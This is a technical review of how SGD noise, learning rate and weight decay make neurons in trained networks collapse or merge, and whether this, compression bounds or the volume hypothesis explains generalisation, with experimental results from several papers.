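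Dropping some weak signals does not raise test error. Suppose the label errors add independent random numbers of standard deviation σ to the entries of a large $n \times n$ teacher matrix. The singular directions of the data then carry no usable information about a true signal weaker than about $\sigma\sqrt n$, so no method that relies on them can recover it. The errors alone produce singular values of up to about $2\sigma\sqrt n$. For a student that keeps or drops each signal whole, as SGD does for a while after the learning rate drops, the best cut-off is a singular value of about $2.31\,\sigma\sqrt n$ in the data.

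That cut-off depends on the errors in the dataset. The threshold $c^2/2$ depends on the learning rate and on the noise during training, and nothing in SGD makes the two match. If the learning rate is too low, spurious signals survive, and if it is too high, real ones are dropped too. In practice, experimenters have to choose the learning rate by checking the error on held-out data. Even the best learning rate sets a single cut-off for the whole network, so a rare but real pattern that is as weak as the noise is dropped with it.

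## Counting the independent neurons in trained networks

In the teacher-student model, a collapsed signal is easy to spot because its learned strength goes to zero. An image classifier trained on photographs has no list of signals to check, so Chen and colleagues looked for collapse by comparing the weights of all the neurons in each layer and counting how many distinct neurons were left.

### How the count works

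Chen and colleagues represented each neuron by one vector, made of its incoming weights followed by its outgoing weights. They first removed vanishing neurons, meaning those whose incoming and outgoing weights had less than 10% of the largest norm (length) in the layer. For each pair of the remaining neurons, they calculated a normalised distance:

$$\operatorname{dist}(w_p, w_q) = \frac{2\,|w_p - w_q|^2}{|w_p|^2 + |w_q|^2}.$$

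The distance is 0 for identical vectors and 2 for vectors at right angles, whatever their lengths. They then grouped neurons less than 0.1 apart and counted the groups. For example, if 100 of a layer's 512 channels have vanished and the other 412 fall into 60 groups, the layer has 60 independent neurons, about 12% of its width.

Such groups can't arise by chance. In the first 512-channel layer of VGG-16, each channel has about 6,900 incoming and outgoing weights. Two random vectors with that many entries are almost perpendicular, and the cosine between them has a standard deviation of about 0.012. Two neurons whose weight vectors have equal length need a cosine of at least 0.95 to be grouped together.

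The paper describes its cut-off for identical neurons in two ways, one stricter than the other. In the main text, neurons count as identical if their distance is less than 10% of their norms, which for vectors of equal length means an angle of at most 6 degrees. The appendix gives a normalised distance of 0.1, which allows 18 degrees. Neurons 18 degrees apart are clearly related, but merging them would change what the network computes.

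The formula can also overcount independent neurons. Joudaki and colleagues found that neurons can act as clones even when their individual weights differ, and the formula counts these clones as separate. In ResNet-18, normalisation layers let channels do the same work with incoming weights of different lengths, so these channels can look far apart. The formula can undercount too, because one unusually large neuron raises the threshold for the whole layer and can make many ordinary neurons count as vanished.

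### More noise, fewer neurons

Chen and colleagues applied the count to VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and to ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection of photographs with 100 classes. Both networks used GELU instead of ReLU.

They first checked whether merged neurons had matching outgoing weights as well as matching incoming weights, since SGD keeps two neurons identical only if both match. They sorted a layer's neurons by incoming weights alone, then plotted the distances between the neurons' incoming weights and between their outgoing weights in that order. The same blocks appeared in both plots. They also tracked the distances during training. In layers with little collapse, the distances soon settled around 2. In layers with strong collapse, a second peak grew near 0, so the neurons merged during training and did not start out alike.

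After 100,000 steps, networks trained with higher learning rates typically had a smaller fraction of independent neurons. In VGG-16, the fraction dropped sharply at the first layer with 512 channels. In ResNet-18, it went up and down from one layer to the next, which fits the stricter conditions for layers joined by residual connections.

All of these runs also used a weight decay of 0.0005, which acts faster at a higher learning rate. The label noise experiment avoids this confound. Chen and colleagues gave a chosen percentage of the images in each batch a random wrong label and trained for a million steps. More label noise left fewer independent neurons in both networks.

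However, label noise in a classifier doesn't average to zero, unlike the label noise in the theory. Suppose 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10 are wrong on each draw. Averaged over many draws, the label of a cat photograph is then 90% cat and about 1.1% each of the other nine classes. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the average gradient is exactly the one that these softened labels would give without any noise. Softened labels favour less confident outputs, which a network can produce with smaller weights. The wrong labels therefore changed the average gradient as well as the noise, and the runs don't show how much of the collapse came from each. Training the same networks on the softened labels would show how much collapse remains without the label noise.

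Batch size did not have the effect that the theory predicts. The noise strength is proportional to η/b, so halving the batch size should have about the same effect as doubling the learning rate. When Chen and colleagues varied the batch size at a fixed learning rate of 0.02, the number of independent neurons changed with no steady trend. They suspected that the cause was drawing images without replacement or the random transformations applied to them. They tested neither idea, and the transformations are an unlikely cause because their noise also averages out over a larger batch.

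Weight decay may partly explain these results. Over a fixed number of steps, a higher learning rate increases the total decay, but a different batch size does not. If decay did much of the shrinking, the learning rate would matter much more than the batch size, which is roughly what the experiments found. Noise spread over many weight directions could also make the trend less clear, because it pushes whole neurons away from zero.

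### Cutting the learning rate early or late

Practitioners often keep training at a high learning rate long after the loss has stopped falling, because this makes the network do better on new data once they lower the rate. The teacher-student model could explain why, since its surplus directions keep collapsing while the loss stays flat. Chen and colleagues tested this explanation on both image classifiers.

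They trained the networks at a learning rate of 0.1, saved copies after 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 steps, and continued training each copy at 0.01. Training loss and test accuracy were already flat by 10,000 steps, yet the copies whose learning rate was cut later reached higher final test accuracy. These copies also had a lower fraction of independent neurons at the time of the cut. Both results are averages over eight runs and match the prediction.

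Weight decay alone, without any gradient noise, could also have lowered the count. These runs used momentum of 0.9, which carries most of each step into the next and makes the effective learning rate ten times as large. Weight decay therefore shrinks a weight that receives no gradient by a factor of $e$ every 2,000 steps, to 0.7% of its starting size after 10,000 steps and two billionths after 40,000.

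Weight decay can also make neurons merge after the loss flattens, so this pattern is not by itself evidence of gradient noise. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) studies ReLU networks with one hidden layer that start from large weights and train with weight decay. These networks first fit the data quickly, with little alignment between neurons. Their errors then reach a slowly changing balance with the weight decay, and over this long second stage the neurons group into a limited number of directions. Networks that start from small weights end up with grouped neurons even without weight decay, but they have no separate stage of rapid fitting beforehand.

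The link to accuracy is a correlation. The extra 30,000 steps at a high learning rate may change much else in a network besides the number of distinct neurons, and anything that changes steadily over those steps will also track the final accuracy. Chen and colleagues counted the neurons when they cut the learning rate, so the result does not show how many were still merged when training ended.

A better test would change the number of independent neurons without changing the length of the high-rate phase. An experimenter could take the copy from step 40,000, add a little independent noise to every weight so that the merged neurons differ slightly, and then cut the learning rate. According to the collapse explanation, the network would regain its surplus independent neurons much faster and should lose some of its advantage over the copy from step 10,000.

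### Large steps without weight decay

The simplest way to rule out weight decay as a cause is to remove it. *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* reports experiments without weight decay on networks ranging from small ReLU models to DenseNet-100, an image classifier with many connections between its layers. The experiments used the common schedule of a large learning rate followed by a cut.

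In the large-step phase, the training loss dropped quickly and then levelled off, which the paper calls loss stabilisation. On a parabola, gradient descent with a fixed learning rate almost always either converges or diverges. Other losses allow a range of learning rates at which it instead jumps back and forth across a valley. Take one weight θ with the loss $\tfrac14(1-\theta^2)^2$, which has a minimum at θ = 1. At a learning rate of 1.1, the weight ends up alternating between 0.81 and 1.12, and the loss never falls below 0.015. For SGD on a model of this kind with varying inputs, the paper proves that the loss stays between two positive levels forever if the largest and smallest inputs differ by less than about 12%.

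The gradient noise does not fade while the loss stays high. As the weights bounce across the steep directions of the loss, the noise slowly moves them along the flatter ones. The paper conjectures that this slow movement shrinks the gradient of the network's output on each training example, and that in ReLU networks this leaves fewer neurons active on each example.

To test the conjecture, the experimenters measured the average fraction of neurons in a layer that are active on a training input, counting neurons whose activations have a correlation of at least 0.95 as one. The fraction fell during the large-step phase, and fell further the longer that phase lasted. In the last block of DenseNet-100, it was typically 50 to 60% after training with small steps and 10 to 20% with large ones. The test error also fell. On CIFAR-100, without data augmentation or momentum, it was about 60% with small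 steps and 35% with the best large-step schedule.

A smaller experiment used a target that the student network could certainly represent. The teacher had two neurons in each of its two hidden layers, and the student had ten in each and was trained on 50 examples. After 10,000 steps, all the training schedules had reached the same training loss of about 0.001, but the students that had trained longer with large steps had a lower test loss and sparser activations.

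These runs show that large steps can simplify a network without weight decay. But they measure the share of neurons active on each image, whereas Chen and colleagues count neurons by their weights. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons and a different ten respond to each of ten classes. Only 10% are active on any one image, yet all 100 are necessary. In a ReLU network with 100 neurons that learned 12 points on a curve, neurons stopped activating on the data while their weights stayed well away from zero. The weight-based count would not treat such neurons as vanished. At still higher learning rates, this network became too simple to fit all 12 points.

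*SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* leaves open whether sparser features cause the lower test error on natural images.

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, measured a third quantity, how much of its test accuracy a network keeps after pruning. They trained networks at a constant learning rate with no explicit penalty on the weights, mostly until the networks classified every training example correctly. They then deleted between 10 and 90% of each network's neurons or filters. Networks trained at higher learning rates kept more of their test accuracy. The result held across several architectures, including ResNet-18 on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

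This kind of pruning mainly detects neurons that contribute little. A layer full of duplicates may still be hard to prune, because deleting one of two identical neurons removes its contribution unless its outgoing weights are added to the other neuron's. The experiment therefore provides more evidence about neurons that go to zero than about neurons that merge.

Barsbey and colleagues also proposed a mechanism for some of the benefits of a high learning rate that does not involve gradient noise. Their datasets contained misleading shortcuts, such as a digit's colour, which usually but not always matched its class. A network learns the shortcut first and gets the exceptions wrong. High learning rates make the weights and outputs grow fast, so the network soon makes these mistakes with high confidence. With two classes and an output score of 1, the loss on a wrong answer is about 4 times the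 loss on a right one. At a score of 5, it is about 750 times as large. If one example in 40 is an exception, the exceptions' share of the total loss rises from 10% to 95%. The resulting large gradients break up the part of the network that relies on the shortcut. Full-batch gradient descent with large steps should have much the same effect.

Other experiments showed little simplification without weight decay. Galanti and colleagues saw almost no effect of batch size on rank when they trained without it. Rangamani and Unal trained multilayer networks to predict the running times of matrix multiplications, with weight decay of 0.001, 0.0001, 0.00001 or none. Only the networks with the strongest decay ended up with weights aligned with their features, which implies that those weights were low-rank. The spread of the features around their targets shrank toward zero even without decay, but with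 strong decay this happened in earlier layers. Together with the sparse activations in DenseNet-100, this suggests that a network's features can become simpler while its weight matrices keep most of their rank.

### How large a learning rate helps

Neither the neuron count nor the activation measure shows when a high learning rate becomes harmful. *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?* (Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues, 2024) tested this with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The network was modified so that only the direction of its weights affected the output, and the length of the weights was held fixed, which keeps the effective learning rate constant and means weight decay has no effect.

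They trained networks at a range of constant learning rates, then continued at a small one. At low rates, the first phase converged to a minimum, and continuing at a smaller rate did not improve it. At very high rates, the networks did no better than guessing. In between, the loss hovered around a constant level, as in loss stabilisation. Only the lower part of this middle range gave the best final accuracy, which hardly depended on the small rate that followed. Higher in the range, dropping straight to the small rate gave worse networks, though lowering the rate gradually could recover the lost accuracy.

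To see what the networks had learned, Sadrtdinov and colleagues built a classification task with 16 features, each of which was enough to classify an input correctly. They tested the trained networks on inputs in which only one feature carried information. Networks trained at low learning rates had learned a little of every feature but none well. In the best range of rates, they relied mainly on a few features. As the rate rose further, they gradually lost the ability to use any. Results on images were similar. In the best range, ResNet-18 relied most on patterns of medium fineness, which tend to be useful for recognising objects.

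As the learning rate rises, the number of features in use therefore falls and eventually, in a sense, falls too far. Sadrtdinov and colleagues contrast this with earlier reports, including that of Chen and colleagues, in which sparsity only increases with the learning rate. The findings are compatible, because a network with very few distinct neurons can have lost the useful signals along with the spurious ones. We would expect the same from soft thresholding when the noise is strong enough to remove real signals. But Sadrtdinov and colleagues did not count neurons, and their single-feature accuracies can't show whether the neurons had merged.

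### Merging in steps

Ramachandran and Sra tracked neurons as they merged during training, whereas the experiments above compare networks at a few points. They call two neurons linked once the distance between their weight vectors falls below a small threshold, and the link lasts until the distance exceeds a larger threshold. Neurons linked directly or through other neurons form a cluster.

They argue that in networks with nested structure, clusters join in blocks. The cleanest test used two small networks built from the same units and trained on the same task, with SGD and weight decay. One was a single flat layer, where any two neurons can merge on their own. The other was a binary tree, with pairs of units feeding a unit at the next level up. Two whole branches of the tree are interchangeable, just like two neurons in a layer. Units in different branches count as merged only when all their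 parameters on the way to the top match, so they can merge only if the shared units above them in each branch merge too.

With 32 units at the bottom, the tree collapsed into a single cluster in 15 of 32 runs. The flat layer never did, and stopped at 2.3 clusters on average. In three cases the tree's largest cluster grew by 16 units at once, when its two halves joined. But in both networks the largest cluster usually grew by one unit at a time, which accounted for 60 to 74% of its increases.

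Runs with different random draws merge at different times, and Ramachandran and Sra used this spread to detect mergers. Suppose that in a fraction $w$ of the runs the largest cluster has already grown from one neuron to two. Its average size is then $1+w$ and its variance is $w(1-w)$, so the relative variance is

$$\frac{w(1-w)}{(1+w)^2}.$$

This is zero before any run has merged and after all of them have, and it peaks at 1/8 when a third of the runs have merged. The first peak in the tree reached 0.125 when 34% of the runs had merged. Later peaks were taller than the formula predicts because by then the runs had spread over more than two cluster sizes.

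The theory also predicts when the peaks occur. If all pairs of clusters are equally likely to merge, regardless of size, each doubling of the cluster size takes about twice as long as the one before. A simulation with six neurons and label noise gave a ratio of about 2.0 between the first two peak times. This match is weaker support than it seems, because the theory predicts 2.5 for exactly six neurons, and about a third of the pairs were already within the threshold at the start.

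In the tree, by contrast, the largest cluster reached 4, 8, 16 and 32 units after 1,659, 1,922, 2,200 and 2,701 steps on average, with no sign of the times doubling. Ramachandran and Sra attribute this to weight decay, which at their settings shrinks leftover differences between branches by a factor of $e$ every 1,000 steps, regardless of the branches' size. So in their clearest example of merging in blocks, weight decay determines the timing.

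For larger networks, they replaced the cluster count with the effective rank of one weight matrix, which equals the full rank when all singular values are equal and approaches 1 when one dominates. They looked for peaks in the variance of the effective rank across runs and fitted a constant ratio between successive peak times. Then they generated 1,000 random signals with the same frequency content as the data but no real events, and checked how often these fitted the pattern at least as well as the real data.

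| Task | Ratio between peak times | Random signals that fitted as well |
|---|---|---|
| Modular arithmetic (Transformer) | 2.11 | at most 0.1% |
| Heart Disease | 1.71 | 4.9% |
| FashionMNIST (images of clothing) | 1.57 | 10.7% |
| Abalone | 1.28 | 15.6% |
| German Credit | 1.99 | 80.2% |

The evidence for regular steps is good for one task, modest for a second and weak for the rest. German Credit has the ratio closest to 2, but random signals reproduced its pattern four times out of five. A dataset of handwritten digits gave only one peak, so there was no ratio to fit. Effective rank can also fall without any merging, if a few singular values grow while the others stay the same.

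### A Transformer trained with AdamW

The modular-arithmetic network is a small Transformer, the architecture behind large language models, with one layer and 512 feed-forward neurons. It learned to add two numbers modulo 17 from 202 examples. Such networks often show grokking, meaning they fit their training examples early but start to answer new ones correctly only much later. The three variance peaks came at about 4,500, 9,500 and 20,000 passes through the data, just before the jump in accuracy on new examples. Ramachandran and Sra do not claim that the collapse in rank was the only cause of the jump. The matrix whose rank they tracked holds the network's representations of the numbers, so the peaks are not direct evidence about the feed-forward neurons.

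They tested their trapping condition for AdamW on those neurons every 100 passes. The condition holds when the average push, weight decay and noise together tend to bring a pair of neurons closer. In three runs with dropout switched on, as in training, it held at 50 to 62% of checkpoints for two fixed pairs and at 62 to 66% for pairs that were already close.

These figures are only a little better than a coin toss, and they hardly test the role of noise. Gradient noise was negligible in this network, so the condition effectively tested whether weight decay was stronger than the gradient. When a pair did move closer, the squared distance typically fell by a factor of $e$ every 800 to 1,400 steps. Weight decay alone would have taken 333 steps, so on balance the gradient slowed the merger.

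Sudden spikes in the loss, which can occur when training with Adam and weight decay, also repeatedly set back the merging. This run had 44 of them, about one every 680 passes. Between spikes, pairs moved closer in 53 to 60% of the intervals, and in the fastest phase the squared distance fell about 4,000-fold. Spikes then pushed pairs apart again, but the two fixed pairs still ended the run closer than they began.

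By the end of training, 62 to 100% of the sampled pairs had come within the merging threshold at some point, mostly because weight decay was driving both neurons toward zero. Among the neurons that were still clearly active, merging had reduced the number of distinct ones by 17 to 24%, and the largest cluster held 4 to 17% of them. Most of the shrinkage in this Transformer came from neurons that died.

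The settings make it hard to extend the result to language models. The noise was weak because the batches came from so few examples, whereas a language model sees mostly new text at every step. The weight decay of 0.5 was also several times the 0.1 that is common for large language models. Both differences would make noise play a larger part in language models than it did here, but we would still not know whether it pulls whole neurons together or pushes them apart. Ramachandran and Sra leave measurements in large-scale training to future work, and *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* describes a theory of the same grouping in Transformers as an open problem.

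Barsbey and colleagues also fine-tuned a larger Transformer, a Swin vision model pretrained on ImageNet, using AdamW to classify photographs of faces. As with the image classifiers, higher learning rates made the network easier to prune and improved its accuracy on the group of images where it was lowest. Because the network had already learned from over a million images, the experiment shows how the learning rate affects fine-tuning, but not whether neurons collapse when a Transformer of that size learns from scratch.

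## Does this explain why overparameterised networks generalise?

The way SGD shrinks large networks seems to solve the memorisation puzzle. A network that ends training with few independent neurons works like a small one, so it has less room to fit chance patterns in its training data. Its generalisation gap, meaning the error on new data minus the error on the training data, therefore stays small.

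There is good evidence that some image classifiers shrink during training, although weight decay seems to cause much of the shrinking. But SGD doesn't shrink networks enough to generalise on every dataset. The Inception network that Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained had a gap between training and test accuracy of about 14 percentage points with true labels and about 90 with random ones. If size explains this difference, the network must have ended up much smaller on the true labels. On the random labels, any pull towards a smaller network was too weak to stop it from memorising all 50,000.

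### How small is small enough

To get a generalisation guarantee from a network's size, theorists measure that size in bits rather than neurons. Suppose a code, fixed before anyone sees the training data, gives every network its own string of bits, and no string is the beginning of another. For any one network fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality says that the probability that its true error exceeds its error on $n$ random training examples by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$.

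Training picks its network after seeing the data, so the guarantee has to hold for every network in the code at once. Allow a network with a $K$-bit string a failure probability of $\delta\,2^{-K}$. In a code of this kind the terms $2^{-K}$ add up to at most 1, so the chance that any of the guarantees fails is at most δ. Setting $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2} = \delta\,2^{-K}$ and solving for ε gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

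$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{K\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 0.08 if $K$ is 1,000 bits, 0.26 if it is 10,000 and 0.83 if it is 100,000. Guessing among ten classes gives an error of 0.9, so even a network that fits its training data perfectly is guaranteed to beat guessing only if $K$ is below about 117,000 bits. That is 15 kilobytes, or about 3,650 weights at the usual 32 bits each.

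VGG-16, in which Chen and colleagues found large blocks of nearly identical neurons, has roughly 15 million parameters. If collapse halved the number of independent channels in every layer, about three quarters of the weights would become redundant, because each weight joins a channel in one layer to a channel in the next. That would leave 3.75 million weights. The bound on the generalisation gap would be about 29 at 32 bits per weight and about 5 at one bit. Neither bound is informative, because an error rate cannot exceed 1. To get under 117,000 bits at 32 bits per weight, VGG-16 could keep only about one channel in 64.

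A bound of 29 is too loose for the neuron count to prove anything about the gap, which may still be small. A more direct reason for doubt is that the Inception network that memorised 50,000 random labels had 1.65 million parameters, fewer than half as many as the shrunken VGG-16 would have.

### The best compression bounds

Describing a network can take far fewer bits than storing its weights. In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) trained networks in a form that takes few bits to describe. They started from random weights $\theta_0$ and restricted the trained weights to the form $\theta = \theta_0 + Pw$, where $P$ is a fixed random matrix and $w$ is a short list of $d$ numbers. A small program can regenerate $\theta_0$ and $P$ from a random seed, so only $w$ takes many bits to describe. They then rounded the entries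 of $w$ to a few shared values and gave the more common values shorter codes. A larger $d$ fits the data better but makes the description longer, so they searched for the $d$ with the best generalisation guarantee.

Their guarantees come from a PAC-Bayes bound, a refinement of the formula above. It replaces $K\ln 2$ with a measure of how far the trained network departs from a prior, which is a preference among networks that the theorist chose beforehand. The table gives upper limits on the error on new data, at 95% confidence. The last column is for networks that were first trained on a different dataset.

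| Dataset | Error from guessing | Best earlier bound | Lotfi and colleagues | With pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 21.7% | 11.6% | 9.0% |
| FashionMNIST | 90% | 46.5% | 32.8% | 28.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 89.9% | 58.2% | 35.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99% | 100% | 94.6% | 81.3% |
| ImageNet | 99.9% | 96.5% | 93.5% | – |

On MNIST the best network took up 0.38 KB, or about 3,000 bits. The CIFAR-10 bound is a big improvement, but it is still higher than the error rate of good classifiers, which get only about 5% of new CIFAR-10 images wrong.

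On ImageNet, compressing a network to tighten the bound can leave it a poor classifier. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018), which gave the first useful bounds for networks of practical size, estimated that an ImageNet classifier with 70% test accuracy would have to be compressed to about 30 KiB to give a sharp bound. Lotfi and colleagues compressed theirs to 46.3 KB. At that size, with about 1.28 million training images, the simple formula allows a gap of about 0.32 between training and test error, so most of their 94% error bound must come from mistakes on the training images.

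Lotfi and colleagues obtained a much lower bound of 16.6% for CIFAR-10, but it explains less. They trained on part of the data first and applied the bound only to what the network learned from the rest. They showed that bounds of this type amount to little more than testing a finished network on held-out images.

The compression bounds separate true labels from random ones. Anyone who has the 50,000 images and a network that reproduces all their labels can recover those labels by running it. Random labels among ten classes take about 3.3 bits each, or 166,000 bits in total, and no code can shorten them on average. The network's description must therefore be at least about that long, so the bound on its error rate exceeds 1. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the labels of CIFAR-10, every bound was 100% error. They also found that a convolutional network compressed better than a plain multilayer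 network with the same number of parameters (500,000), but lost this advantage when they shuffled the pixels.

For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the bound was 74.68% with SGD and 75.3% with full-batch gradient descent. For a small network on MNIST, the full-batch bound was slightly better, at 11.20% against 11.55%. Gradient noise was therefore not needed for these guarantees. However, the comparison is weak evidence about stochastic collapse. Training changes only $w$, and swapping two entries of $w$ does not swap two neurons, so the mirror symmetries that keep dead neurons dead and duplicated neurons identical are absent.

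Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, argue that the tightness of these bounds doesn't explain generalisation. As they added training data, the compressed network's training error grew until it tracked the test error. The training error made up much of the bound, while the complexity term hardly changed on either MNIST or CIFAR-10. Lotfi and colleagues concede that their bounds favour models with fewer parameters, although larger models tend to generalise better.

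Later work extended the approach to language models. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first non-trivial bounds, but the compressed models wrote ungrammatical text, according to *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024). The 2024 paper counted tokens (words or pieces of words) as data points instead of whole documents, which makes $n$ much larger, and gave bounds for models of 70 billion parameters. However, *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) points out that the 2024 bound for LLaMA2 applies to a version with weights rounded to two bits. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) bounds ordinary trained networks indirectly, by computing a bound for a stand-in network and accounting for how often the stand-in disagrees with the original. Its stand-ins include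 compressed networks made with the method of Lotfi and colleagues.

None of these bounds uses the number of independent neurons. Collapse could still make a network easier to compress, but nobody has yet used this to prove a useful guarantee for a network like VGG-16.

### Training without gradient noise

If stochastic collapse were the main reason why networks generalise, removing the gradient noise should make them generalise much worse. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 and then with all 50,000 images in every step. Accuracy on new images fell from 95.70% to 75.42%, which at first sight fits that prediction. They then changed the full-batch training one piece at a time.

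| Training | Steps | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer, with a gentler learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Also limiting the length of the gradient | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Also a gradient penalty and a doubled learning rate | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| Same penalty, computed on blocks of 32 images | 3,000 | 95.68% |

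Most of the original difference was not due to noise. Both methods made 300 passes through the data, but a full-batch pass is a single step, so the full-batch network had taken only 300 steps. Training it for longer and limiting the gradient's length, which prevents occasional huge steps when training becomes unstable, recovered 18.4 of the 20.3 points.

These runs still flipped and cropped the images at random, which is another source of noise. Without these changes to the images, the full-batch recipe reached 89.17%, compared with 84.32% for SGD with its default settings and 90.07% after Geiping and colleagues retuned SGD. They also trained on a larger, fixed dataset containing ten altered copies of each image, made in advance. Full-batch training, now deterministic for a given set of starting weights, reached 95.11% with this dataset, and SGD reached 95.20%.

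The recipe also worked on other networks. It raised VGG-16's accuracy from 46.95% with plain full-batch training to 93.91%, close to SGD's 94.42%. Random noise did not replace good settings. When Geiping and colleagues added a little independent noise to the full-batch gradient in the 300-step run, accuracy fell to 61.41%.

### What the gradient penalty puts back

Advocates of gradient noise can answer that Geiping and colleagues removed the noise and then restored its effect by hand. Their penalty adds to the loss

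$$\frac{\eta}{4}\;\overline{|\nabla L_B|^2},$$

where $L_B$ is the loss on one fixed block of images and the bar denotes an average over the blocks. Theorists derived this term as the average effect of SGD's finite steps, and Chen and colleagues list it among the known implicit biases that differ from stochastic collapse.

Along a single weight direction, the penalty on minibatch gradients and SGD's attraction to an invariant set have almost the same effect. Near the set, a batch with curvature $h$ has gradient $h\theta$. The penalty is $\tfrac{\eta}{4}\overline{h^2}\theta^2$, which adds $\tfrac{\eta}{2}\overline{h^2}$ to the rate at which full-batch descent pulls the weight to zero. Each SGD step changes the logarithm of the weight by $\log(1-\eta h)$, or about $-\eta h - \tfrac12\eta^2h^2$. Averaging over batches and dividing by $\eta$ gives a rate of $-\bar h - \tfrac{\eta}{2}\overline{h^2}$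 per unit of training time, which contains the same extra term, $\tfrac{\eta}{2}\overline{h^2}$.

In the earlier example with η = 0.1 and batch curvatures of −5 and 4, $\overline{h^2}$ is 20.5, so the penalty adds a pull of 1.025 toward zero against an outward push of 0.5. With the penalty, full-batch descent shrinks the weight to zero without any randomness, by about 5.2% per step, compared with 5.1% for a typical SGD run. Without it, full-batch descent pushes the weight away from zero.

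The penalty can pull a whole neuron towards zero more strongly than the noise does. Noise spread over many directions pushes a neuron's weights away from zero, but the penalty pulls them towards zero in every direction, because it penalises any gradient that a block produces. So the penalised full-batch networks may have lost more neurons than the SGD networks, and counting their independent neurons would help show whether they did.

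This reply is limited because the penalty accounts for little of the accuracy. The full-batch network reached 93.85% without it. The remaining 1.85 points cut the error from 6.15% to 4.30%, a useful gain, but a network at 93.85% already generalises well. All of these runs also used weight decay, which can shrink a network without noise or a penalty.

### Networks that nobody trained

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, trained networks with several methods that use no gradients. The simplest, Guess and Check, redraws all the weights at random until the network fits the training data. On small training sets, these networks did about as well on new data as networks trained with SGD. Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that good solutions take up much more of the space of possible weights than bad ones, so almost any search finds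 a good one.

Small differences in flatness can produce enormous differences in volume. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) explains that if one minimum is twice as flat as another along each of $N$ parameters, it has $2^N$ times the volume. It also reports earlier tests in which minima had significantly smaller volumes when the networks were trained on deliberately wrong labels.

Buzaglo and colleagues proved a version of the hypothesis in 2024 for weights that can take only a fixed set of values. A simple count shows why it works. Suppose a network with 5 neurons per layer can solve the task, and we draw a network with 100 per layer at random. In the large network, 10,000 weights connect two neighbouring layers. For five neurons in each layer to copy the small network, the 25 weights between them must have the right values, and the 475 weights that connect the other neurons in the first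 layer to the five in the second must be zero. The other 9,500 can have any values. If each weight has $Q$ possible values, a random draw gets these two layers right with probability $Q^{-500}$, whereas one exact setting of all the weights has probability $Q^{-10{,}000}$.

Let $p$ be the probability of drawing a network that computes the right function. Guess and Check needs at most about $1/p$ draws on average, so it chooses among about that many networks. This means $\log_2(1/p)$ replaces $K$ in the compression bound, and the guarantee depends mainly on the size of the small network and only weakly on the size of the large one.

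In this argument, the large network acts like a small one without collapsing. The 95 spare neurons have no influence on the five that matter, but they keep random incoming weights and random weights to one another, so Chen and colleagues' method would count them all as independent.

*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) extended the proof to deep ReLU networks with continuous weights. The chance of drawing any exact setting of continuous weights is zero, so the small network must keep working when its weights change slightly. If a network of width $w$ and depth $d$ explains the data, a random fit of width $W$ and depth $D$ has an error of at most about $wdWD/n$, leaving out constants and logarithms. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong and the random network has to fit those too, the bound becomes about $W\varepsilon$ for deep enough networks. With 100 neurons per layer and 1%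 wrong labels, that bound is 1, so the theorem is a weak guarantee for wide networks on noisy data.

### Random networks against trained ones

Mingard and colleagues argued in 2021 that SGD behaves much like random sampling, ending at each function about as often as random weights that fit the data would. Peleg and Hein (2024) point out in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* that this approximation assumes infinitely wide networks. They compared SGD and random sampling directly in small networks, using each method to collect 2,000 networks that correctly classified 16 images of the digits 0 and 7.

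With the starting weights that Chiang and colleagues had used, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, SGD averaged 83.6% on new images and Guess and Check 82.8%. Weights of that size make the network's outputs large, so once SGD has fitted the training images, the loss and its gradients are tiny and learning nearly stops. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess and Check did not improve, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network leaves its classifications unchanged. When Peleg and Hein started SGD from networks that Guess and Check had found, which already fitted the training images perfectly, it improved almost all of them.

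They then varied the size of the networks. Wider networks did better when trained with SGD, but width made little difference to random networks. Extra depth made random networks worse, and it made SGD-trained networks worse or left them about the same. They concluded that the benefit of width comes from SGD and the harm from depth comes from the architecture, at least with so few images.

Those results concern SGD as a whole, including its gradient, and they are unlikely to involve stochastic collapse because the runs were so short. Each lasted only 480 steps, with 16 images, batches of two and 60 passes through the data, whereas Chen and colleagues' image classifiers lost neurons over tens of thousands of steps.

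Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, tested larger training sets. Guess and Check would take far too long on them, so they restricted each weight to +1 or −1 and used a random walk that avoids accuracies it has already visited often. From the walk they could estimate how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy, and hence the accuracy of a typical random network that fits all the training images. One such estimate took 645 hours. Their smallest network gave these test accuracies on MNIST:

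| Training images | Random fit | Full-batch training | Mini-batch training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

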